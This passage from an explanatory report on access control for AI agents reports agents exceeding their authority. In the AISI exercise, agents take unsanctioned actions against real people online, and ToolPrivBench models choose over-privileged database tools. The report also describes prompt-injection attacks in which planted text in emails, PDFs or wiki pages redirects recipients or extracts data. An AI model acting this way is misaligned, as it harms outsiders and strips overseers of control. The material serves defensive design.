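Conditions on past actions are useful when two steps are harmless separately but not together, such as opening the payroll folder and then writing to an outside address. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check for such combinations, including SEAgent, which looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agents' interactions, and VIGIL, which checks the order of tool calls and the values passed between them. Both can account only for events they observe.

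*Access Control for Agentic AI* traces the idea to usage control, a model that predates AI agents. In usage control, using a resource can change the attributes that later decisions depend on, and the system keeps checking whether the use is still allowed for as long as it continues.

The record of past actions has to be outside the agent's control. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the agent stores each principal's permissions, the actions so far and six ceilings. The ceilings limit the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of different domains, and computing costs. An agent can't negotiate a higher ceiling, and ceilings can only fall along a delegation chain.

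### Labels that follow the data

The sensitivity label can come from information-flow control, which labels data when a program first reads it and then works out the labels of anything made from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called Fides.

Fides uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data. If data *z* comes from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read *z*:

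readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose a draft uses an email that Dana and customer 4411 may read, and a note that Dana and the fraud department may read. Only Dana may read both, so the draft can't go to the customer. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Language models make it hard to calculate labels precisely, because it is difficult to tell which parts of the input affected an answer. By default, Fides assumes that all of them did and gives the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Before each tool call, ordinary code then compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules:

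- **Trusted action:** an agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced its decision to do so.
- **Permitted flow:** an agent may send data only to people who may read it.

The permitted-flow rule doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker can get. In the tests, an email needed to satisfy only one of the two rules.

On their own, these rules would leave the assistant unable to do much. The first complaint it opened would make its whole context untrusted, and from then on the trusted-action rule would block it. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. A complaint about a late parcel might go like this:

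1. The assistant searches the mailbox. It gets the customer's number, which the mail server has verified, but only a placeholder, `#email_1#`, for the text of the email.
2. It asks a second model, which has no tools, whether `#email_1#` is about a late parcel. The second model can answer only yes or no.
3. The answer is yes, so the assistant fetches the delivery record.
4. The second model writes a reply from the email and the record, and Fides stores it as `#reply_1#`.
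5. The assistant saves `#reply_1#` as a draft without having seen the text.

The answer in step 2 is technically untrusted, but a policy can accept it because a single yes or no can hardly carry an attacker's instructions. A planted instruction could still make the second model give the wrong answer or write a bad reply, but it could not make the assistant call a different tool or write to a different person. If the assistant needs to read the email directly, it can replace the placeholder with the email's text, but its context then becomes untrusted.

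### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's user tasks, without the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Environment | GPT-4o, unprotected | GPT-4o, Fides | o1, unprotected | o1, Fides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
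| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against Fides. (These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as attacks counted as successful even though the policy had blocked the call.) When Fides hid text but ran without its policy checks, 21 injections succeeded. With the checks but without the hiding, the GPT-4o agent completed only 20.0% of the Slack tasks.

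The office workspace may be a poor guide to the loss in Dana's office, even though it looks the most similar. Only 5% of its tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads, compared with about 44% in banking. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A clerk's work also depends heavily on what customers write, so the firm's loss will probably fall between those in the office workspace and banking.

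Security measures now reduce task completion less than they did then. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Microsoft, point out that the original comparison was unfair to Fides because the unprotected agent could act without asking anyone, whereas real products often ask a person to confirm consequential actions. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent could complete without any confirmations. With GPT-5, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 35.1% on its own, and Fides completed 57.1%. Prudentia, a version of Fides that tells the planning model about the labels and policies, completed 72.7%, about the same as the 72.3% that the ordinary agent completed with unlimited confirmations.

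The extra planning costs money. For office tasks with GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimate that Prudentia costs an average of 3.9 cents per task, compared with 1.0 cent for a simple agent with label checks.

Labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Labels also follow only the data, so an outsider can still learn something from an agent's actions. If the assistant offers vouchers only to customers the firm has secretly marked as likely to leave, a voucher reveals that its recipient has been marked, even though the message contains nothing confidential.

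### Evidence and permission

Labeling a source as trusted doesn't specify which decisions it may be used for. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy the report to Bob as well. Both are relevant to the task and might be accurate. But the directory only provides evidence about whom the existing permission covers, while sending the report to Bob would require a new permission.

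In Dana's office, the grant might allow the assistant to send one reply to the customer who complained. The assistant can look up the address in the customer's record. If the complaint ends with "please copy my brother, who paid for the parcel", the assistant has learned something useful and could mention it to Dana, but it is still not allowed to write to the brother, even if he did pay.

The same applies to sources inside the firm, such as the wiki page with the returns department's address. Dana's colleagues wrote the page, so its label would be "trusted". But if it also contained a request for a copy of every complaint, treating that request as permission would let anyone who can edit the wiki decide who receives customers' emails.

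Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that sends a source the question "is this draft approved for external release?" and accepts only yes or no. The answer is too short to contain a planted instruction, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so the system has to check that the source is authorised to approve the release. By contrast, a wrong answer about whether an email concerns a late parcel only makes the assistant look up the wrong record.

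An enforcement point can apply the distinction by checking whether a piece of information is used to choose an option the grant already allows or to add a new one. Suitable evidence is enough for a choice between allowed options, but a new option has to come from a source with the authority to widen the grant. The firm can give a source some of this authority in advance, for example by letting the assistant follow instructions from a manager's task list as long as they involve only reading records and saving drafts.

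An assistant that reads emails from strangers is a much easier target than a clerk, who can judge whether a request is genuine and answer for the decision. That is a reason to hold the assistant to a stricter rule, though not everyone would accept one this strict, because office workers act on reasonable requests from customers all the time and a clerk might well copy in the brother.

### Leases for a single task

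IntentCap, which Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, introduced in September, builds this distinction into the permission itself. It issues leases, which are short-lived permissions for one operation. A lease states the operation, the object, the arguments, a budget, an expiry and how far the agent may delegate it. Each of these fields has to come from the right source:

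| Source | What it may contribute | In Dana's office |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | the goal, the selected objects, allowed destinations and approvals | reply to customer 4411 about the late parcel |
| Workflow instructions | the procedure | check the compensation rules before drafting |
| Tool definitions | the available operations and the credentials they use | the mail server can send an existing draft |
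| Running environment, including files and tool results | observed values | the parcel arrived nine days late |

A source cannot fill in a field that belongs to another source. The customer's email is part of the running environment, so it can influence the reply's text but not its recipient.

The paper's own example is a user who wants tables from two PDFs and one issue created in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo` instead. IntentCap handles this in four steps:

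1. Ordinary software labels each input by where it came from. A user's message counts as the user's request, and a tool's response counts as the running environment.
2. The system extracts the most that the user has authorised, here the two files and the repository `org/proj`.
3. A language model proposes a lease and points to the part of the user's request that names the repository.
4. A checker made of ordinary code accepts or refuses the lease. Nothing in the user's request names `attacker/repo`, so the checker refuses a lease for it.

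The rule also prevents accidents. Even with no attacker involved, an agent might mistake a table heading in the PDF for the repository's name, and the checker would refuse that lease for the same reason.

Combining the sources can only narrow what the agent may do, because the user's request sets the outer limit. If *U* is the set of actions that the request authorises and *L* the set that a lease allows, the checker requires

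*L* ⊆ *U*.

The workflow instructions may restrict the order of the steps, and the tool definitions may rule out operations that don't exist, but neither can add a destination to *U*. The language model that proposes the lease can't either, so a hijacked model could propose a useless lease but not a wider one. Zheng and colleagues leave a formal rule for combining the sources to future work, so for now this property depends on the checker's code.

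The approach works best when users make specific requests. "Answer today's complaints" doesn't name a customer for the checker to match, so Dana would have to select the complaints in the program or authorise a rule for finding them.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker by replaying recorded events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It accepted none of the 3,746 events that should have raised a security concern, and it covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate set. When they made the checker treat all four sources as a single trusted source, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%. When they merged only two sources at a time, it still accepted between 43% and 50%.

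These results show that the checker's other rules would have caught few of the attacks. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would perform in use, because replayed events don't react to a refusal and the tests didn't include attackers who target the labelling or the model that proposes leases. Zheng and colleagues also haven't measured how much delay the checks add. Text that a user pastes into a message is especially hard to handle because it arrives as part of the request but may come from a stranger, so the prototype doesn't let it fill in destinations or approvals.

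### Totals that several agents share

An IntentCap lease for creating an issue works only once. The checker verifies the lease and marks it as used in a single step, before the action takes effect. But if several agents each have a single-use permission, those permissions don't limit the task as a whole.

Suppose a parcel is lost and Dana lets the assistant buy one replacement. The assistant starts two sub-agents to try different suppliers, and gives each a token to buy one item. Each token is checked separately, as with the spending ceilings in Prakash's tokens. Both sub-agents find the item, both tokens are valid, and the firm pays for two. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example to show that the authority for a task can't be worked out from individual credentials.

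One remedy is to divide the total beforehand. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time add up to no more than what their parent has left. But with a single item, the assistant would have to choose one sub-agent before it knew which supplier had stock.

A shared count lets either sub-agent buy the item, but a simple version can fail. If each sub-agent reads the count, makes its purchase and then updates the count, they can get in each other's way:

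| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | reads 1 | 1 |
| 3 | buys an item and writes 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | buys an item and writes 0 | 0 |

A and B both followed the rule, and the final count looks right. The error happened because B read the count after A checked it but before A changed it.

To prevent this, the system has to check the count and reserve an item in one indivisible step, which means that it finishes one agent's request before it starts on another's:

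*reserve(n)*: if *available* ≥ *n*, move *n* from *available* to *reserved* and reply yes; otherwise reply no.

| Step | Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the task begins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A asks to reserve one item and gets a yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B asks to reserve one item and gets a no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A's purchase goes through | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At every step,

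*available* + *reserved* + *spent* = *total*,

and *available* never falls below zero. The agents therefore can't spend more than the total, however many of them there are and in whatever order they ask. This holds only if every purchase goes through the reservation step. A sub-agent with a company card number could simply buy the item on a website.

Lost messages are harder to deal with. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task with a limit of two payments, one for each of two agents. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends its own, but the reply is lost. The software controlling the agents treats A as failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget, and B uses it to make a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, bringing the total to three, one over the limit.

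Their solution is to keep the unit reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. If nobody can find out, the system writes the unit off and never reuses it. The firm might then miss a legitimate purchase, but it won't exceed the limit. Each purchase also needs an identifier that stays the same when an agent tries again, so that the supplier can recognise a repeated order. Zhou and Zhang caution that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. If it orders from another supplier, the identifier no longer shows that this is the same purchase.

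A shared count also requires a connection. If A and B lose contact with it and with each other, neither can tell whether the other has bought the item. Zhu and Wang prove that a single unit can't safely remain available to both then. The system can give the unit to one agent beforehand so that it can buy the item while disconnected, but the other has to wait, even if the first never uses its unit. Databases have long used similar methods, known as escrow, and Zhu and Wang extend them to agents that delegate to one another. They checked their protocol with formal models and simulated crashes, but not with real language models.

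The same method works for things other than money. *FactGate* (2026) uses a shared ledger to limit the total data that a task and all its delegated agents may see. In Dana's office, a planted instruction might get the assistant to start ten sub-agents and have each fetch two customer records. All twenty records could leak if each agent had its own limit, but a shared limit of five would block the sixth request, whichever agent made it. Repeating an earlier query doesn't count toward the limit, so a sub-agent can look again at a record the assistant has already fetched.

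A limit on each task doesn't limit the total for a day. If Dana starts thirty tasks and each allows one purchase, the assistant can buy thirty items without breaking any rule. To cap the daily total, the firm needs a second count that covers all the tasks, and each purchase has to reserve a unit from both counts.

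## What an added interface does to risk

The firm's proposed change fills in one cell of the access matrix. How much risk it adds depends on the assistant's other permissions, listed in the same row, because an outgoing message can contain anything the assistant has read. Giving the same sending tool to an assistant that could read only weather forecasts would pose little danger to anyone's data.

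### Counting new paths

A simple way to measure this is to count the paths by which data can leave the firm. Each path runs from a source the assistant can read to a channel it can send through, so *r* sources and *s* outgoing channels give *r* × *s* paths. The assistant can currently read three sources (the shared mailbox, the customer records and the wiki) and has no outgoing channel, so there are no paths. This assumes the firm has closed the "ready" folder loophole. Data can still leave in a draft, but only if Dana sends it.

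| Step | Sources | Outgoing channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm adds "send mail" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It adds a form for messages to the parcel company | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| It adds the delivery history | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Each new channel adds a path from every existing source, and each new source adds a path to every existing channel. Connecting the delivery history today would add no paths, because the assistant has no channels yet. A firm can therefore reach a dangerous combination through changes that each look minor. Whoever approves access to the delivery history sees no way for the data to get out, and whoever later approves the sending tool may not know how many sources the assistant has by then.

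Outsiders can exploit all of these paths, because a prompt injection in one email can specify any source and any channel. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something an agent reads and a source of hostile instructions. They suggest keeping two graphs, one showing who has passed authority to whom and another showing where information comes from and where it can go. The sending tool adds one right to the first graph and three routes to the second.

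The count is crude because it treats every path as equally bad. A leaked wiki page about opening hours matters much less than a leaked customer record, and a channel that reaches only the customer who complained is safer than one that reaches any address. Information-flow labels could also block some paths without removing a tool.

Channels are also easy to miss. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that any tool that can make a web request can pass on stolen data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A web search brings in information and also sends the search terms to another company, so the firm should count it as both a source and a channel.

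The count misses harm that doesn't involve data leaving. If the assistant could update customer records, a planted instruction could make it change a delivery address, and the count would stay the same. Counting one agent at a time also misses routes through a second agent. Suppose the assistant could edit the wiki, and the marketing team's assistant reads the wiki and sends newsletters. The first assistant could copy customer data into the wiki, and the second could send it out in a newsletter, although the first still has no outgoing channel.

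### Two design tests

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a yes-or-no test instead of a count. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of these properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

Dana's assistant has the first two properties, and the sending tool would add the third. The properties often come from different tools, so checking each tool separately is not enough. A single tool server can also have all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public reports that anyone might have written, access private projects, and publish proposed code changes containing private data.

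Willison lists attacks of this kind on products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. But when a user combines tools from several suppliers, which MCP makes easy, no vendor can close that channel for them.

The test assumes, with good evidence, that some injections will succeed. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes an October 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

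Willison also acknowledges the main weakness of the three-property test, that it covers only data theft. An assistant that reads customers' emails and can cancel orders might pass the test if it had no private data, but any stranger could try to get orders cancelled by emailing it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by widening the third property. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session:

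- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's own example is an email assistant much like Dana's, and its three permitted pairs would look like this in her office:

| Pair | Restriction | In Dana's office |
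|---|---|---|
| B and C | the agent reads only trusted senders | it answers colleagues but not customers |
| A and C | the agent has no sensitive data | it answers customers from public wiki pages |
| A and B | the agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | it drafts and Dana sends |

The last row shows the current arrangement. If the assistant could send replies freely, it would have all three properties, so the rule would require Dana to check each draft before it went out, as she does now. Limiting the recipients would help less here than in Meta's example, because the customer who wrote the email may be the attacker.

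An agent can also change pairs during a session. Meta describes one that starts by browsing the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses its ability to communicate, in a switch that has to be one-way.

Willison at first preferred Meta's rule, but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* he objects that the rule treats the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that takes untrusted input (A) and can change things (C) can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's email could get the assistant to send fraudulent messages from the firm's address. Meta could reply that the firm's mail system is a "sensitive system", so this assistant has all three properties. But if "sensitive" covers everything that an attacker could misuse, few agents will have only A and C. Willison concedes that an exception for this pair would spoil the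 rule's simplicity.

Both tests work well as warnings because they are quick to apply and catch when a new tool takes an agent from two properties to three, which a review of the tool alone would miss. Passing them is weaker evidence of safety. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

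### More tools, and more that act

The number of combinations to check has grown quickly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. About 4,900 of these tools existed in January 2025, and the total grew 36-fold in roughly a year. Downloads of the servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

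Stein sorted the tools into three types: those that read data, those that help an agent reason, and those that act, for example by editing files or sending email. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Half of all published tools only read data, so the shift comes largely from which tools people choose to install.

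General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Almost all of those downloads (94%) involved tools that act. General-purpose tools make paths hard to count. A mail tool adds one outgoing channel, but a browser adds one for every website that accepts text, and each site it visits may also contain planted instructions. With a browser, the assistant would have two of Meta's three properties before the firm connected any data.

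Higher-stakes tools are also spreading. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AI coding agents helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so the effort of writing tools limits their supply less than it used to.

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers, and these count installations, not tool calls. Each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, even those nobody used. The figures leave out servers that agents reach over the web, and they may mostly reflect developers trying things out. The classification is also imperfect. A language model classified the tools and servers, and human reviewers agreed with it on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts for 81% of tools, and on whether a server is general-purpose for 72% of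 servers. The growth is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact shares are uncertain.

### Do agents pick stronger tools than they need?

A new tool may be far more powerful than most tasks require. Suppose the assistant already has the records tool, which returns one customer at a time, and the firm adds a command line on the database server for occasional reports. The firm would then rely on the assistant to keep using the records tool for ordinary lookups.

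*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. It has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and logs, while the powerful ones write straight to the database or use master credentials. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and the agent has five turns to finish.

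The benchmark counts a failure when the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Errors caused many of these failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to help. It cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues had more success with training that specifically targeted this unnecessary use, which reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

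The benchmark's measure understates the problem. Every ordinary tool works on the second call, but the measure ignores an agent that tries each one once and then switches to a powerful tool. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios in October on eight models and counted any use of a powerful tool. They also tested two remedies. One was a label on each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, and the other was an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a stronger one. These are the results for the five larger models:

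| Model | Any powerful tool, no remedy | With labels | With labels and instruction | Completed without a powerful tool, no remedy | With labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
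| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The table shows that the labels mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool, though they cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the benchmark's own measure from 38.4% to 19.1%. In one scenario, with the labels alone, the model tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. When it was also given the instruction, it called the first tool again, and the call worked.

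Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A firm might well prefer that to an unexpected database command. Newer models may do better than any of these, and the benchmark makes errors far more common than they would be in most offices. Without errors, the two small Qwen models that Parkinson and colleagues tested used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. But services sometimes fail, and Dana's assistant might turn to the command line during a brief fault in the records tool. If the firm wants the command line used only for reports, an enforcement point should refuse it for everything else.

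### An exercise with open internet access

Agents can also use spare access in ways nobody planned for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes one case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting real-world harm.

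The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools for the task, and it had not expected them to use that access on outsiders. They did so without breaking out of their isolated environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent goes beyond its task with access it already has. Bhushan contrasts this with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

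Willison's test and Meta's rule are both about attackers who plant text, so neither is designed for this behaviour, which the institute attributes to the agents' pursuit of their assigned task. Meta's rule might even have permitted the setup, because the agents could read the internet and act on it, but the institute had isolated them from its other systems.

As in ToolPrivBench, difficulty seems to have contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. That explains only part of the behavior, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. The conditions were also unusual because the institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

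The case still shows that access can become more dangerous as models improve, even if permissions stay the same. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to these tests.

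### Showing the agent fewer tools

A firm can reduce spare access by giving an agent each tool only when the task reaches the point where it is needed. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method for this called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also lists facts that a trusted step must establish first. Sending an email, for example, requires the fact "recipient confirmed". Before each step, ordinary software does the following:

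1. It finds the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal.
2. It selects the tools for the next step in that sequence.
3. It removes any risky tool whose required facts are missing.
4. If that leaves nothing, it offers a tool that can establish a missing fact. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

The best sequence is the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk,

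where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The firm chooses λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether a parcel arrived. It could email the customer, which is one high-risk step with a score of 1 + 4λ, or look it up in three low-risk steps with a score of 3. The lookup wins whenever λ is above 0.5. At the default of λ = 2, the scores are 9 and 3.

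Iyer and Babu compared five ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show. To make the test as hard as possible, they replaced the language model with a simple program that obeys every planted instruction that names an available tool. The test included 182 ordinary tasks and 240 attacks.

| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
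| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware causal gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The second row shows that the number of tools is an unreliable measure of safety. Matching tools to the request hid about 90% of the risky ones, yet every attack still succeeded because the tool the attacker wanted remained available. The last two methods showed almost the same number of risky tools, but only gating withheld the targeted tool in every attack. With λ set to 0.5, gating still stopped every attack but completed only 89% of the tasks.

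The result was the same when seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, replaced the simple program. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the software showed the tools needed for the next step, and never with gating. Every model completed all the tasks that required a risky action. Gating used about 17% more tokens, partly because of the extra confirmation steps.

These numbers reflect the design of the software and the test more than how often attacks would succeed in practice. The zero is built in, because the software refuses every call to a hidden tool. The test produced 25% because 20 of the 80 tasks used for the attacks offered a risky shortcut. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves, and they haven't yet tried the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

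The protection also depends on who can set the required facts. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text set "recipient confirmed" and similar facts, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Gating also doesn't control what an agent does with a tool once it is available. In Dana's office, the customer waiting for a reply may have written the planted email, in which case the software would correctly confirm the recipient and make the sending tool available to a hijacked assistant.

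Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels rate each tool separately, so they miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. The records tool, for instance, would count as low-risk whether or not the assistant can send mail. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. For now, the firm would need someone to review the assistant's whole set of tools whenever it adds one.

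## Telling a wider permission from a narrower one

Adding a tool clearly gives an agent more access. It is harder to tell whether a policy has become wider or narrower when an administrator replaces one customer number with another, deletes an exception, or rewrites ten rules as one. Length is a poor guide, because a shorter policy can allow more than a longer one.

### The set of allowed actions

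A reliable test compares what the two policies allow. Let *Allow*(*P*) be the set of all actions that policy *P* allows. Changing *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*Allow*(*P*′) ⊆ *Allow*(*P*),

and a widening otherwise. A rewrite that leaves the set unchanged counts as a narrowing. A single new action makes the change a widening, however many others it removes.

Suppose the firm gives Dana's assistant permission to reply to customers who wrote in today but removes its access to everyone else's records.

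| Action | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record of a customer who wrote in today | yes | yes |
| Read any other customer's record | yes | no |
| Create a draft | yes | yes |
| Send a reply to a customer who wrote in today | no | yes |

If the firm has 20,000 customers, this edit blocks access to nearly all of their records. It's still a widening, because the assistant couldn't send anything before. The test identifies changes that give an agent something new, so that someone can decide whether to accept them. It doesn't measure risk, and the firm may well be safer after this edit.

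The firm can apply the removals before anyone approves the edit. Until then, the enforcement point can check each call against both the old and new policies and allow only what both allow. The assistant then loses access to the other customers' records immediately but can't send mail unless the edit is approved.

An "action" here has to mean a full request, with all five inputs to an access decision. Letting the assistant read the same records through a command line therefore widens its permission, as does letting it read them after Dana has logged out. A rule about "customers who wrote in today" covers different people tomorrow, but the permission stays the same because the date is one of the conditions and the rule already covered tomorrow's requests.

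People compared policies in this way before AI agents existed. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) mentions change-impact analysis, an established method for finding differences in what two versions of a policy permit. The comparison is more urgent for agents because their policies may change several times during one task.

### How Progent checks a call

Progent, the system that can restrict an email tool to certain recipients, is built for such changes. A language model writes its policies, and ordinary software enforces and compares them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check a list's length or match text against a pattern.

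A policy for Dana's assistant might contain two rules:

- **Allow** `create_draft` when the recipient is customer 4411 or 4502.
- **Forbid** `create_draft` when there are more than two attachments.

For each call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for the tool in question.
2. It checks the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold.
3. It checks the "allow" rules and lets the call through if the conditions of any of them hold.
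4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

A draft to customer 4411 with three attachments therefore fails at step 2, even though the first rule would allow it. A draft to customer 5120 fails at step 4. The order in which the rules were written doesn't affect the result.

The whole procedure fits into one formula. Let Φ<sub>P,t</sub>(*v*) mean that policy *P* allows a call to tool *t* with arguments *v*. Then

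Φ<sub>P,t</sub>(*v*) = (no "forbid" rule for *t* matches *v*) and (at least one "allow" rule for *t* matches *v*).

After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. In its developers' tests, it returned a message that gave the reason and suggested trying other tools or arguments.

### Comparing two policies

To show that an update is a narrowing, Progent has to establish for every tool *t* that

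for all *v*: Φ<sub>P′,t</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>P,t</sub>(*v*).

In words, the old policy must already allow every call that the new one allows. Progent checks this by giving the formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a set of logical conditions true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If no such call can exist, the update is a narrowing. Testing sample calls couldn't prove this, since there are far too many possible arguments.

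These are the results for four possible edits to the assistant's two rules:

| Edit | A newly allowed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove customer 4502 from the list | none | narrowing |
| Replace customer 4502 with 5120 | a draft to 5120 with no attachments | widening |
| Delete the "forbid" rule | a draft to 4411 with three attachments | widening |
| Add a rule allowing drafts to 4411 with one attachment | none | narrowing |

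Counting rules doesn't show whether an edit widened a policy. In the last two rows, deleting a rule widened the policy, and adding one changed nothing because the first rule already allowed those drafts. If a solver runs out of time on complicated conditions, the safe response is to treat the edit as a widening.

### Updates during a task

Progent changes its policy as the agent learns more:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy.
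2. The agent makes a call, and Progent checks it against the current policy.
3. A model decides whether the policy might need an update. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the call's result, which could contain planted instructions.
4. If an update might be useful, a model reads the result and writes a new policy.
5. The solver compares the two policies. A narrowing takes effect immediately, and a widening needs approval.

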